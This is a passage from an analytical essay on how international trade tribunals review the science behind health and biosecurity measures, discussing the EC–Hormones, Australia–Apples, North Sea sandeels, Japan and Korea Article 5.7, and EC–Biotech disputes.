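2. It verifies that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source. A minority view is acceptable if it has the rigour that scientists in the field expect of legitimate science.
3. It checks whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, which means that the evidence cited gives enough support to the conclusions drawn from it.
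4. It determines whether the results of the assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

The panel never decides whether the assessment is correct. Its experts may help with each step, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

The importance of the testimony in the case depended on the question put to the experts. Dr Cogliano told the panel that Europe assumed there was no safe threshold, while the United States and Canada assumed there was one and that meat residues fell below it. Cogliano thought the evidence had demonstrated neither assumption. Dr Guttenplan cited signs of genetic damage in mouse skin, and thought the hormone a child might take in from treated meat could be within a factor of ten of what the child's body makes in a day. A panel looking for the best science could dismiss these as minority opinions. Under the Appellate Body's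 test they were important, because they suggested that qualified scientists found Europe's reasoning respectable. The panel had reproduced such testimony without explaining why it did not help Europe.

The panel had also noted that three experts, including Guttenplan, saw no appreciable cancer risk from the residues. The Appellate Body replied that determining whether the risk was appreciable was not the panel's task, "much less that of the experts".

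It is hard to say whether Europe would have passed the test. Guttenplan thought that Europe had done "a thorough job" of identifying how the hormone might cause harm, but called the evidence of actual harm weak. For food risks, though, a state only has to assess the possibility of harm, as the Appellate Body confirmed in 2008. The Appellate Body also said that a panel should look for "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". This wording favours the more generous reading of the 1998 ruling, under which a careful written analysis would have been enough.

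The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that Europe's revised ban on oestradiol was not based on a risk assessment, citing the panel's errors on the burden of proof, the standard of review, the misuse of hormones and the choice of experts. After a reversal, the Appellate Body can decide a case itself only if the panel has established enough facts or the parties agree on them. Here the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the parties disagreed about too much, so the Appellate Body made no finding either way. Ten years after the first ruling, nobody had established whether the ban was lawful.

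### Choosing the experts

Article 11.2 requires a panel to consult the parties about its experts. The panel collects names from the parties and from international organizations, asks the candidates about possible conflicts of interest, and lets the parties comment. It then makes the final choice, and may appoint someone a party objects to.

In *US–Continued Suspension*, two of the six experts, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had helped JECFA, the committee of scientists that advises Codex, evaluate these hormones. The United States and Canada relied on JECFA's conclusion that residues from proper use were safe, but Europe disagreed with it in its own assessment. The panel was therefore asking two scientists to judge a criticism of conclusions they had helped reach.

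The Appellate Body held that this violated Europe's right to due process. It did not require proof that Boisseau or Boobis was actually biased, because their connection with JECFA's evaluation gave good reason to doubt their impartiality on the point in dispute. The error affected the result, since both had testified against Europe on genotoxicity, and the Appellate Body said the panel's conclusions rested largely on "an improper evidentiary basis".

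The panel had a practical reason for choosing these experts, since few people know a hormone's toxicology better than those who wrote the international evaluation. But it could have heard JECFA's view by consulting the committee. Still, the ruling makes experts harder to find in a small field. A tribunal on frontier AI would probably have the same difficulty, because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

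### Numbers from expert judgment: Australia–Apples

Australia had kept out New Zealand apples since 1921 because it feared fire blight, a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees. In November 2006 a government agency, Biosecurity Australia, published a risk analysis that would have allowed imports under strict conditions, such as inspecting orchards and disinfecting fruit. New Zealand considered the conditions excessive and challenged them. The dispute also covered European canker, a fungal disease, and the apple leafcurling midge, an insect.

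Australia had to defend the numbers it used in part of its analysis. The case summary *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand*, published by Cambridge University Press, calls the method "semi-quantitative". For each pest, the analysts estimated the likelihood that it would enter Australia, establish itself and spread. They combined this with a verbal rating of the likely biological and economic damage to get the "unrestricted risk", meaning the risk of importing apples with no precautions. If that risk exceeded Australia's appropriate level of protection, which the government described as a very low but not zero level of risk, the analysts recommended conditions on imports.

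Many of the probabilities came from expert judgment, because nobody had measured, for example, how often bacteria pass from a discarded apple to a living tree. The analysts rated such events in words and converted each word into a range of numbers. "Negligible" meant a probability between zero and one in a million. As Powell explains in *How to model a negligible probability under the WTO sanitary and phytosanitary agreement?*, the model used a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, so the average probability of a negligible event was one in two million.

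According to the Third World Network, an organization that follows trade negotiations, New Zealand alleged that three flaws in the model together greatly exaggerated the risk. New Zealand claimed that the upper limit for negligible events was too high, that the uniform distribution was inappropriate for them, and that the analysts had overestimated how many apples it would export.

A simple calculation shows why such small numbers matter. If an event has probability p on each occasion and there are n independent occasions in a year, the probability that it happens at least once is

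P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that two million infected apples a year end up as waste near trees that could catch the disease. If each apple has a one in two million chance of transferring the disease, which is Australia's average, the chance of at least one transfer is about 63 per cent a year. If the true probability is one in a hundred million, the yearly chance is about 2 per cent. Australia's scheme classes both probabilities as negligible. Exaggerating the probability for each apple matters more when the volume of trade is large.

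The panel agreed that the uniform distribution tended to overestimate the likelihood of negligible events. It suggested a triangular distribution over the same range, with zero the most likely value and higher values steadily less likely. Powell points out that this would have changed less than the panel seemed to think. The triangular distribution's average is a third of its upper limit, or one in three million. In the illustration above, the yearly chance would fall from 63 to about 49 per cent, still far above 2 per cent. The upper limit of one in a million affects the result much more than the shape of the distribution below it.

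New Zealand also objected to more than the arithmetic. For fire blight, the panel found too little scientific support for Australia's estimates of how ripe, healthy-looking apples could carry the disease to trees. For the midge, it found that the analysts had not properly considered several factors that would lower the risk, such as how many cocoons on the fruit would still contain living insects. *Australia to Appeal the Apples Panel Report* (2010), a trade law blog post, reports that the Australian minister, Burke, was disappointed and saw "adequate grounds to appeal".

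In *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010), Australia argued on appeal that a panel should accept an expert judgment within the analysis if it fell within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this. It held that the evidence a government uses must be scientifically legitimate, but that the government's reasoning from that evidence must also be objective and coherent. A panel must check that reasoning even where the assessor relied on expert judgment. Assessors must also take into account the international standards for plant health, under which they should document such judgments. Australia's analysts said they had reviewed the literature and used expert judgment, but they often did not explain how they got from the literature to a particular rating. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that the conditions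 for fire blight and the midge were not based on a proper risk assessment, and rejected Australia's complaint that the panel had misunderstood the model.

The Appellate Body did side with Australia on one point, reversing the panel's finding under Article 5.6 that milder measures, such as admitting only ripe apples without symptoms, would be enough. The panel had based this finding largely on the faults in Australia's analysis. A faulty assessment may exaggerate a risk, but its faults do not show how large the risk is, so a panel has to determine for itself whether the milder measure would achieve the importing state's level of protection. Panels therefore examine the science more actively when they compare alternatives than when they review a risk assessment.

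### A tribunal outside the WTO: North Sea sandeels

A recent arbitration between the European Union and the United Kingdom raised similar questions under a different treaty. Sandeels are small fish that many seabirds eat, and European boats catch them mainly for fishmeal and oil. In 2024 the United Kingdom closed its part of the North Sea to sandeel fishing, mainly to leave more food for seabirds and other predators. The closure applied to all boats, but the European Union held almost 97 per cent of that year's North Sea sandeel quota. It challenged the closure under the two sides' post-Brexit Trade and Cooperation Agreement.

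The arbitrators decided the case on 28 April 2025. One of them, David Unterhalter, had presided over the Appellate Body's division in the 2008 hormone case, according to the WTO report. The fisheries chapter requires a party to base its conservation measures on the "best available scientific advice", and both sides agreed that "based on" meant a rational or objective relationship between the measures and the advice, much as in *EC–Hormones*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) held that scientific advice must be objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous. "Available" advice includes advice that a government could reasonably have obtained at the time, even if nobody had written it yet.

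The tribunal described two ways to challenge scientific advice. The complainant can produce better advice, or evidence that would have led to it, or it can show that the existing advice is so flawed that it fails by its own standards. The second way does not require a rival model, although the United Kingdom had in effect demanded one. The tribunal declined to decide whether the WTO's rule on prima facie cases applied, because it had enough evidence without relying on that rule.

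The European Union challenged the computer model behind the English part of the UK's sandeel fishing closure. The model simulated the North Sea food web and predicted that fully closing UK waters to sandeel fishing would increase the total mass of seabirds by 7 per cent in about ten years. To get this figure, the scientists assumed that 58 per cent of North Sea sandeel fishing took place in UK waters. The tribunal found the 58 per cent share difficult to verify and the prediction probably too high. With a share of 39 per cent, the increase could have been as low as 4 per cent.

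The tribunal nevertheless accepted the scientific basis of both closures. It said that critics can always find flaws in an ecosystem model, and that rejecting advice because of them would discourage governments from using such models. Officials had told ministers that the forecasts were uncertain, and a review of the scientific literature broadly agreed with the model. For Scottish waters, the government had relied on a separate literature review, whose quality the European Union did not dispute.

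An overestimate therefore helped defeat Australia's conditions on apples but did not defeat the sandeel closure. The treaties differ, but the estimates were also used differently. Australia's estimates largely determined whether a pest exceeded the acceptable risk, and the analysts had not explained many of them. The British model supplemented other evidence, and a lower figure would still have indicated some benefit for seabirds.

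The United Kingdom lost on proportionality. The agreement obliges each party to "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures. The tribunal held that a government must consider the relevant costs and benefits and weigh them against each other, but the benefits do not have to exceed the costs. A tribunal looks more closely when the costs far exceed the benefits. It should not substitute its own weighing for the government's, but it may check whether the government left out something important.

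Ministers considered officials' estimate that the closure would cost EU vessels about £41 million a year in revenue. But the treaty also gave EU boats full access to UK waters during an adjustment period due to end on 30 June 2026. In the English decision documents, ministers did not properly consider this right or explain why the closure was too urgent to wait. Scottish ministers did consider the right, so the tribunal upheld the Scottish closure and found a breach only in English waters.

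Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* reports that the tribunal found the English closure disproportionate, while the UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* calls the breach "a procedural error" and says that the United Kingdom does not have to reopen English waters. The government's description is closer to the ruling, because the tribunal did not find that the costs outweighed the benefits. The error still mattered, because weighing the costs and benefits properly might have led ministers to delay the closure.

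The arbitrators looked for evidence of what ministers had considered, whereas the Appellate Body in 1998 refused to make a measure's legality depend on that. The difference comes mainly from the words "have regard to", which concern how a government decides. Under a treaty with such words, a state could choose a strict measure but would breach the treaty if it ignored the other side's rights.

### Should tribunals defer more?

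Some scholars think WTO tribunals still examine the science too closely. Andrew Guzman, in *Food Fears* (2004), argued that tribunals are badly placed to judge the substance of health measures and should focus on procedural duties such as transparency. Jacqueline Peel, in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* (2012), asked whether *Australia–Apples* had continued the more deferential approach that the 2008 ruling seemed to begin. Peel has generally favoured giving national regulators more discretion where the science is uncertain and the choice involves public values. Schropp (2012), writing about the same dispute, calls review under factual uncertainty one of the agreement's "second generation" issues, separate from its basic obligations.

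The best argument for deference is that wrongly ruling against a restriction may let a disease into a country that can never get rid of it, while wrongly upholding one means an exporter loses sales until someone corrects the error. The people who would suffer the outbreak elect their government but not the panel. Close review may also discourage careful work, because a long quantitative analysis gives an opponent more assumptions to attack than a short verbal one. The *Australia–Salmon* ruling limits that incentive, because vague verbal statements also failed in that case.

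The argument for scrutiny is that import restrictions often benefit domestic producers, and an official agency with qualified staff can almost always cite respectable studies to support them. A tribunal that checked only the sources would therefore approve nearly everything. Biosecurity Australia would have passed such a check easily. The problem was in how it got from its sources to its ratings, and the panel could find it only by reading the analysis step by step. A tribunal that followed Guzman's emphasis on transparency would catch some of these problems, since Australia's analysts had failed to explain their reasoning, but it would not catch a clearly documented argument that makes no sense.

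Checking the reasoning is therefore worth the intrusion if tribunals also ask whether a flaw changes the result. The sandeel arbitrators did this when they considered what a lower estimate would have meant for seabirds. The apples panel was less careful. It criticized Australia's choice of probability distribution without working out that its own alternative would reduce the average by only a third. A government that loses a case this way has some reason to feel that the judges were doing the scientists' job.

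## Restrictions adopted while the evidence is insufficient

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government that has warning of a danger restrict trade provisionally before anyone has the data to assess it, while the government looks for more evidence. It can act on the information it has, which can include the work of international organizations and the restrictions other members apply. Article 2.2, which otherwise requires sufficient scientific evidence, expressly exempts restrictions under Article 5.7.

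### Precaution in the first hormone case

Europe called its hormone ban precautionary but told the panel that it was not invoking Article 5.7. That article covers provisional measures, and Europe wanted a permanent ban. Invoking it would also have weakened Europe's claim to have a risk assessment, because Europe would have had to argue that the evidence was insufficient for one.

Europe relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before they act against a serious threat. According to the WTO report on the appeal, Europe argued that this principle was already binding on all states as customary law, or was at least a general principle of law. Europe said that, for risk assessment, the principle meant scientists around the world did not all have to agree on how likely or how large a risk was. The United States replied that precaution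 was more an "approach" than a "principle". Canada thought it was not yet a binding principle but might become one.

The Appellate Body declined to decide the principle's status in international law, which it thought unnecessary and "probably imprudent". It made four statements about the principle's place in the SPS Agreement:

1. The agreement does not include the principle as a ground for justifying measures that break its specific rules.
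2. Article 5.7 reflects the principle, but so do the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognize a member's right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards imply.
3. When a panel decides whether there is sufficient scientific evidence, it should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" where the harm may be irreversible, such as loss of life.
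4. Without a clear instruction in the text, the principle does not release a panel from the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation.

The duty to assess risks therefore still applied. The remark about prudence could help a government, because it suggests that a panel should demand less evidence when people may die. Cancer is an irreversible harm, but the remark did not help Europe because the Appellate Body found no assessment that could support the ban. A year later, Japan asked the Appellate Body to read Article 2.2 in light of the precautionary principle and received much the same answer.

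Article 5.7 might have helped Europe most with the hormone MGA. There was no public study of its safety, so Europe could have argued that the evidence was insufficient and cited what scientists knew about related hormones as its available information. It would have had to look for better data and keep the ban under review, but it would not have needed a risk assessment. Europe took this course in 2003, when it provisionally banned MGA and four other hormones.

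### The four conditions

Japan's quarantine rules for fruit produced the first substantive argument about Article 5.7, in *Japan–Agricultural Products II*. Lang (2008) describes the rules in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan prohibited imports of apples, cherries, peaches, walnuts and several other crops. It would lift the prohibition if the exporting country proposed a treatment that protected Japan equally well, usually fumigation combined with cold storage. The exporter had to test the treatment on one variety of a fruit, then run further tests for each additional variety. The United States challenged the further tests, arguing that nothing suggested a treatment that worked on one variety of apple would fail on another.

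Japan defended the tests as scientifically justified and argued, in the alternative, that they were a provisional measure. In its 1999 report the WTO's Appellate Body set out four conditions for such a measure:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The member adopts the measure on the basis of available pertinent information.
3. The member seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
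4. The member reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails any of these conditions is inconsistent with Article 5.7. Japan argued that a member could be exempt from Article 2.2 by meeting only the two conditions for adopting a measure, even if it neglected research and review. The Appellate Body rejected this because Article 2.2 refers to the whole of Article 5.7.

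Japan failed to meet its duties to seek information and to review its restriction. None of the information it had collected addressed the central question of whether differences between varieties affect how well a treatment works. The information a government seeks must be "germane" to assessing the risk, though the treaty does not prescribe research methods or require a result.

The Appellate Body held that a reasonable period for review depends on the circumstances, including how difficult the missing information is to obtain, which the panel had found would be relatively easy in this case. The United States had argued that a 48-year-old testing rule could hardly be provisional. Japan's duty to review the rule began only when the treaty took effect in January 1995, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan had still taken too long.

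Neither tribunal decided whether the evidence was insufficient or whether Japan had acted on available pertinent information, because Japan's other failures were enough to deny it the protection of Article 5.7. Japan therefore had to show sufficient evidence, and it could not do so for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts. Tests had given somewhat different results for different varieties, but nothing showed that the variety had caused the difference.

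Lang objects to the consequence of treating all four conditions alike. If the evidence is insufficient and a government adopts a measure in response to a genuine warning but then neglects its research, the measure loses the protection of Article 5.7. It then has to rest on a risk assessment, which nobody has enough evidence to carry out. Lang would treat the neglect as a separate breach that the government must correct by doing the research, while the restriction stays in place. The wording partly supports this reading, since members "may" adopt provisional measures under one sentence and "shall" seek information under another.

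The United States argued in the Japanese case that a similar reading would let governments keep provisional measures indefinitely. This objection is serious because, if a tribunal could only tell Japan to do more research, American growers would have kept testing every variety while Japan worked at its own pace. Lang accepts that the alternative would need closer supervision after a ruling, which the WTO does not currently provide. Still, the present rule is hard on a country that cannot afford the research, because its people may lose protection against a danger that remains just as plausible.

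### Why uncertainty is not enough

In *Japan–Apples*, Japan invoked Article 5.7 to defend the import conditions it had placed on American apples to keep out fire blight, the disease that Australia later cited against New Zealand. Scientists had studied fire blight for a long time and had plenty of evidence on whether apples spread it. Japan argued that Article 5.7 should also cover uncertainty that remains despite extensive research.

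The Appellate Body disagreed in 2003, distinguishing insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. As the WTO report in *Korea–Radionuclides* restates the test, evidence is insufficient if it "does not allow, in quantitative or qualitative terms," an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientists can assess a risk and still have doubts about the answer. If they conclude, for example, that ripe apples are very unlikely to carry fire blight to an orchard but cannot rule it out, they have still completed a risk assessment.

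Japan also argued that the panel should have considered only evidence that specifically addressed the risk in dispute. The Appellate Body replied that both general and specific evidence count, as long as they make it possible to evaluate the likelihood that fire blight will enter Japan and spread there. Lang takes this to mean only that general studies can help scientists assess a particular risk. On that reading, evidence could be sufficient for one risk from a product and insufficient for another. That seems right, because a government can learn little about whether a crop's genes will spread to wild plants from evidence that the crop is not toxic.

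Japan's risk assessment was inadequate because it discussed fire blight in general without properly evaluating whether apples would transmit it, and it considered only the import conditions Japan already had. But Article 5.7 depends on whether the available evidence would allow an adequate assessment, so a government's failure to carry one out does not make the evidence insufficient.

A risk that scientists have studied thoroughly but still dispute normally falls under Article 5.1. Under that article, a government can already rely on a respected minority view, so it doesn't need a special provision for disagreement. In *US–Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body confirmed that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient.

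But the same ruling made the boundary less clear. It allowed a government to act provisionally on a respected view that questions the link between the evidence and the conclusions about risk, if the doubt is serious enough to prevent a sufficiently objective assessment. A government therefore has grounds for a provisional ban when dissenting scientists argue that existing measurements cannot show whether hormone residues are safe, whereas a claim that the residues cause cancer is material for a risk assessment.

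### When sufficient evidence becomes insufficient

Europe's provisional ban of 2003 raised the question of whether evidence can become insufficient after scientists have used it to assess a risk. JECFA, the Codex advisory committee, had assessed all five banned hormones, and Codex had set standards for four of them. The panel in *US–Continued Suspension* inferred that the evidence had once been sufficient. It held that the existing evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question the "fundamental precepts" of existing knowledge.

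The Appellate Body reversed the panel. In the passages that Weiler and colleagues reprint, it describes scientific change as a spectrum, from small advances that leave earlier conclusions intact to rare revolutions in a field. The panel's test came close to requiring a revolution. In the Appellate Body's view, it is enough that new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. The possibility of further research is not enough, since scientists can always do more.

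The dispute over children's hormone levels shows the difference between the two tests. A 1994 study by Klein and others measured oestradiol with a method about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. It found that children before puberty had much less of the hormone than scientists had thought, which makes any hormone they get from meat more significant. As a hypothetical example, if a serving of treated meat contained 1 per cent of the amount a child's body was thought to make in a day, but the body made only a tenth of that amount, the serving would equal 10 per cent of the child's daily production.

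The panel's experts disagreed about the study, according to the WTO report. Dr Sippell called the more sensitive methods a "quantum leap" and thought the existing data were insufficient. Dr De Brabander could not say that JECFA's data were bad, but thought scientists had to check them with modern methods. Dr Boobis said nobody had adequately validated the new method, though he accepted that hormone levels in boys were lower than scientists had believed. The panel was not convinced, partly because the study measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban. The Appellate Body said low natural hormone levels were central to Europe's refusal to set a safe daily intake for any of the six hormones, so the panel should have looked further into the connection.

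This result is sensible because a better measuring instrument can undermine an old safety finding without proving that the product is dangerous. Similarly, a more sensitive test could undermine the approval of an AI model by revealing abilities that earlier tests missed.

Before the appeal, Lang criticized the panel's test as too strict and proposed that good reason to doubt the earlier evidence should be enough. The Appellate Body's test is close to Lang's proposal. How the test applies is less clear when a regulator finds a flaw in an old assessment by rereading it, with no new data. The Appellate Body mostly refers to new evidence, but it also accepts a respected view that questions existing conclusions, which may include a careful reanalysis.

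The panel had also said that a government's chosen level of protection should not affect whether the evidence is sufficient, because the amount of risk a country tolerates does not change how large the risk is. The Appellate Body thought this too rigid. A government that wants more protection than an international standard provides may have to investigate matters the international body did not consider. For example, a government that tolerates no risk may need data on young children, even if an assessment of the average adult might be enough for a government that tolerates some.

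A government's chosen level of protection does not decide whether the evidence is sufficient. That judgment must remain "a rigorous and objective process". Otherwise a government could make any evidence insufficient by announcing that it accepts no risk. An international risk assessment does not decide the question either. The exporting country can use it as evidence that an assessment is possible, but the importing country can try to rebut it.

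Vecchione argues in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* that WTO tribunals give defendants a nearly impossible task by requiring them to prove that sufficient evidence does not exist. In Vecchione's view, this has prevented any application of the precautionary principle. The requirement in the 2008 ruling was more manageable. Europe had to identify the gaps that prevented an assessment, and the panel could limit its review to those gaps. A government that restricts a product because data are missing should be able to say which data, and it also needs to know this to plan its research.

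The Appellate Body reversed the finding against Europe's provisional ban but could not decide whether the ban was lawful, as with the permanent ban on oestradiol. Europe has therefore not yet won under the Appellate Body's more generous test.

### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

In *Korea–Radionuclides*, the panel applied all four conditions to measures Korea adopted after the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Korea first required extra tests on Japanese food and later banned particular products. After news of leaks from the plant in 2013, it banned all fish from eight prefectures and required further testing.

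According to the WTO report, the panel accepted that the evidence was insufficient in 2011, when regulators did not know how much radioactive material had escaped or what kinds. Korea's early measures also closely followed Japan's own. The panel thought the evidence was sufficient by 2012 and 2013. Doubts remained about the leaks and about contamination of the sea, but the experts agreed that testing the food was the best way to find out what was in it.

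The panel also found that Korea had not based the blanket ban and the 2013 testing rules on available pertinent information. Korea had listed various documents, including a Codex standard, but had not shown that it based the measures on them. It had sought information from Japan, as Article 5.7 requires. In 2014 it announced a review of its 2013 measures, but it never finished the review and gave no good reason for stopping. The panel concluded that none of the measures met all four conditions, though the first testing rules failed only because Korea had not reviewed them in time.

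In 2019 the Appellate Body declared these findings "moot and of no legal effect" because the panel had no mandate to rule on whether Korea had complied with Article 5.7. Japan had not claimed a breach of that article when it asked for the panel, and Korea had not invoked it as a defence that would excuse its measures. Korea had argued instead that the lack of evidence was relevant to questions raised by Japan's other claims, such as whether food from Japan and from other countries posed similar risks, and whether a milder measure would protect Koreans well enough. The panel could consider those arguments, but only in deciding Japan's other claims.

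The Appellate Body did not decide whether the panel's reasoning was right or whether the panel should have put the burden of proof on Korea. The panel's findings cannot count as a ruling against Korea, but they show how soon after an emergency a tribunal might expect an ordinary risk assessment.

### Temporary gaps and lasting ignorance

Critics can fairly object that Article 5.7 suits a government that is waiting for data, but not one facing a danger that research may never clarify. The Appellate Body itself described insufficiency of evidence as a "transitory" state in 2008. Lang points out that some uncertainty comes from the methods of risk assessment and would remain after any amount of study. In the hormone dispute, for example, a study large enough to detect the cancer risk Dr Lucier estimated would need more people than have ever lived. A duty to keep seeking evidence may achieve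 very little if no experiment can settle the question.

A government may also know too little to adopt even a provisional measure, because Article 5.7 requires some information that indicates a possible risk. Europe argued in 2008 that whenever a measure did not rest on a risk assessment, the evidence must be insufficient and a provisional measure might be justified. The Appellate Body disagreed, because there may be no pertinent scientific information pointing to a risk, and then even a provisional measure is unwarranted. The requirement keeps governments from banning products on pure speculation, but they may have to wait for a first sign of harm, which is a poor policy if that sign could be a catastrophe.

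Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement requires a government to make a real effort to find the missing information, but not to succeed. The time it has depends partly on how hard the information is to obtain, and in an emergency a panel must also take the pressure of events into account. The article sets no final date for a provisional measure, so a government could review its measure, explain why the evidence is still insufficient and keep the restriction. Japan lost the dispute over its fruit tests because the missing information was fairly easy to get and it had looked for the wrong things. A government that had worked hard on a difficult problem would not necessarily lose under that ruling.

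When research has gone as far as it can, a government can instead justify a restriction under Article 5.1. For food, that article requires only a careful evaluation of possible harm, so a government that accepts no added risk could base a permanent ban on lasting uncertainty about hormone residues.

This answers most of the criticism for food, where scientists usually know something about a substance and how much of it people eat. It works less well for pests and diseases, where a mere possibility of harm is not enough. It is weakest for a danger that scientists take seriously but cannot yet assess, when no promising research exists. A government could keep a provisional measure in place only by reviewing it repeatedly, and the rulings do not establish how many inconclusive reviews a panel would accept.

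## Delayed approvals and national bans: EC–Biotech and Mexican corn

If a product needs official approval, a government that distrusts it can keep it out without a ban by leaving the application undecided. Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement therefore require members to complete approval procedures without undue delay. A WTO panel first interpreted that duty in *EC–Biotech*, after Europe had gone almost five years without approving a genetically modified (GM) crop. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually to make them survive weedkillers or resist insects. The panel also ruled on bans by individual European countries on GM crops already approved for all of Europe. In 2024 a panel under the North American trade agreement applied much the same test to Mexico's restrictions on GM corn.

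### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Nobody could plant or sell a GM crop in Europe without prior approval, and regulators could grant it only if a risk assessment found no danger to health or the environment. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, describes the procedure:

1. A company applied to the national authority of the country where it first wanted to market the crop, and that authority assessed the risks.
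2. The other member states and the European Commission could object to the assessment.
3. If they could not settle their differences, a European scientific committee assessed the crop again and the Commission drafted a decision.
4. A committee of member states voted on the draft. If the draft did not get a qualified majority, which is a large majority of weighted votes, it went to the Council of Ministers, which had three months to decide.
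5. If the ministers could not agree either, the Commission could adopt its own draft. The national authority that had received the application then gave its written consent.

European law set no time limit for the GM approval procedure as a whole. Europe approved a GM crop in October 1998, then approved no more for several years. In June 1999 environment ministers agreed to tighten the main law, but Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought the changes did not go far enough. These five countries declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until Europe had adopted full rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Those rules were not in place until late 2003.

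Under the voting weights of the time, the five countries had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. But a deadlock among governments sent the decision back to the Commission, which could then approve the crop alone. The halt therefore also depended on the Commission's reluctance to overrule the governments.

No authority formally decided to suspend approvals. According to Wüger, member states repeatedly asked applicants for more information, and companies had to revise and resubmit their applications when the new law replaced the old one in October 2002. Some crops passed every European stage, but the national authority then withheld its final consent.

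The law also let a member state provisionally restrict an approved crop on its own territory if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, gave it reason to think the crop was dangerous. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg used this safeguard clause to impose nine bans on types of maize and oilseed rape. The European scientific committees reviewed the governments' reasons and found that they justified none of the bans. The governments kept the bans, and the Commission did not take them to court.

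### The complaint

The United States, Canada and Argentina began the case in May 2003. They accepted, at least for the purposes of the dispute, that Europe could require approval before sale. They complained that Europe had stopped operating its own approval system, both in general and for 27 specific applications, and that the nine national bans had no scientific basis.

Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) record in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a note for the UN trade body UNCTAD, that the United States blamed Europe's halt on approvals for encouraging some developing countries to restrict GM crops. Europe said it was defending every WTO member's right to assess such crops carefully before allowing them onto the market. The panel took more than two years to reach its conclusions, which the WTO published in a 1,087-page report in September 2006.

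The SPS Agreement covers pests, diseases and unsafe food but does not mention genetic modification, so the panel first had to decide how far it applied. The panel interpreted these categories broadly. For example, a GM plant that spreads where people do not want it can count as a pest, and a gene inserted into a food crop can count as an additive. Most of Europe's concerns about health and the environment therefore came under the agreement. If a rule also had a purpose outside the agreement, such as informing consumers, the panel would treat it as two measures and judge the second under other WTO agreements, which do not require a risk assessment.

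Argentina also argued that Europe discriminated against Argentine crops by allowing ordinary crops to be sold while GM crops waited for approval. The panel rejected this claim because Argentina had not alleged that Europe treated European GM crops any better, so nothing showed that the delay was due to the crops' foreign origin. As with the hormone ban, a rule against discrimination was of little use against a restriction that applied to domestic and foreign products alike.

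### Why the moratorium was not an SPS measure

The US Trade Representative's summary of the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, reports that the panel found a general suspension of approvals between June 1999 and August 2003. Europe had denied that there was one. The panel called it a "de facto" moratorium because no one had formally adopted it. The five governments, the Commission or both had blocked final approvals by acting or failing to act.

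The complainants wanted the panel to treat the moratorium as an SPS measure in its own right. If the panel had agreed, Europe would have had to base the moratorium on a risk assessment. As Wüger explained before the ruling, that assessment would have had to support treating all GM crops alike. The panel would therefore have come close to ruling on whether GM crops as a group were dangerous.

The panel avoided this question by classifying the moratorium as a decision about procedure. *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO's summary of the case, explains that Europe had only delayed its final decisions on whether to approve the crops. The panel found that Europe had not applied the delay to achieve its chosen level of protection, so the duties to assess risks and to have sufficient scientific evidence did not apply to the moratorium or to the delays in particular applications.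 But the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel still ruled against the moratorium because of its effect on the approval procedures.

This classification is somewhat artificial. The five governments had called for a suspension because they were worried about health and the environment, and a stalled approval keeps a crop off the market just as a ban does. A government could in theory avoid the duty to assess risks by never deciding. The rule against undue delay mostly prevents this, because it requires the government to decide, and a refusal must then rest on a risk assessment. An exporter that wins a case about delay gains only the right to a decision, which may still be a refusal.

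### What makes a delay undue

Annex C requires members to publish the normal processing time for approvals or tell applicants how long to expect, to check promptly whether an application is complete, and to ask only for information they need. It also requires that approval procedures be "undertaken and completed without undue delay". The panel found that Europe had breached this requirement, which no panel had interpreted before.

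The panel took "undue delay" to mean an unjustifiable loss of time and considered the reason for a delay more important than its length. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, a member may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its health and safety requirements. This has to be judged case by case, and they think the flexibility is essential for developing countries, whose regulators often lack staff and money.

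The panel then considered two possible justifications for the general moratorium. One was that Europe's approval law was inadequate and the authorities were waiting for better rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The panel replied that rules not yet adopted were not requirements, so no time was needed to check whether a crop met them. If Europe thought such safeguards essential, it could have attached them as conditions to individual approvals.

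This reply assumes that regulators can impose requirements in individual decisions while the legislature is still debating them. That may be realistic for a label on a bag of seed, but less so for a tracing system that involves every mill and food company on a continent. However, if pending legislation were enough to justify delay, a government could suspend approvals indefinitely by continually revising its law.

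Europe's other justification was that the science was changing, so caution was needed. The panel accepted that caution may lengthen a procedure, but only within reasonable limits, since otherwise it would "swallow the discipline" against delay. Europe could still have made decisions, because the SPS Agreement allows provisional restrictions when evidence is insufficient. The panel added that a regulator could also approve a product for a limited time or subject to conditions, or reject it and reconsider if circumstances changed.

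I think this is the most useful part of the ruling.

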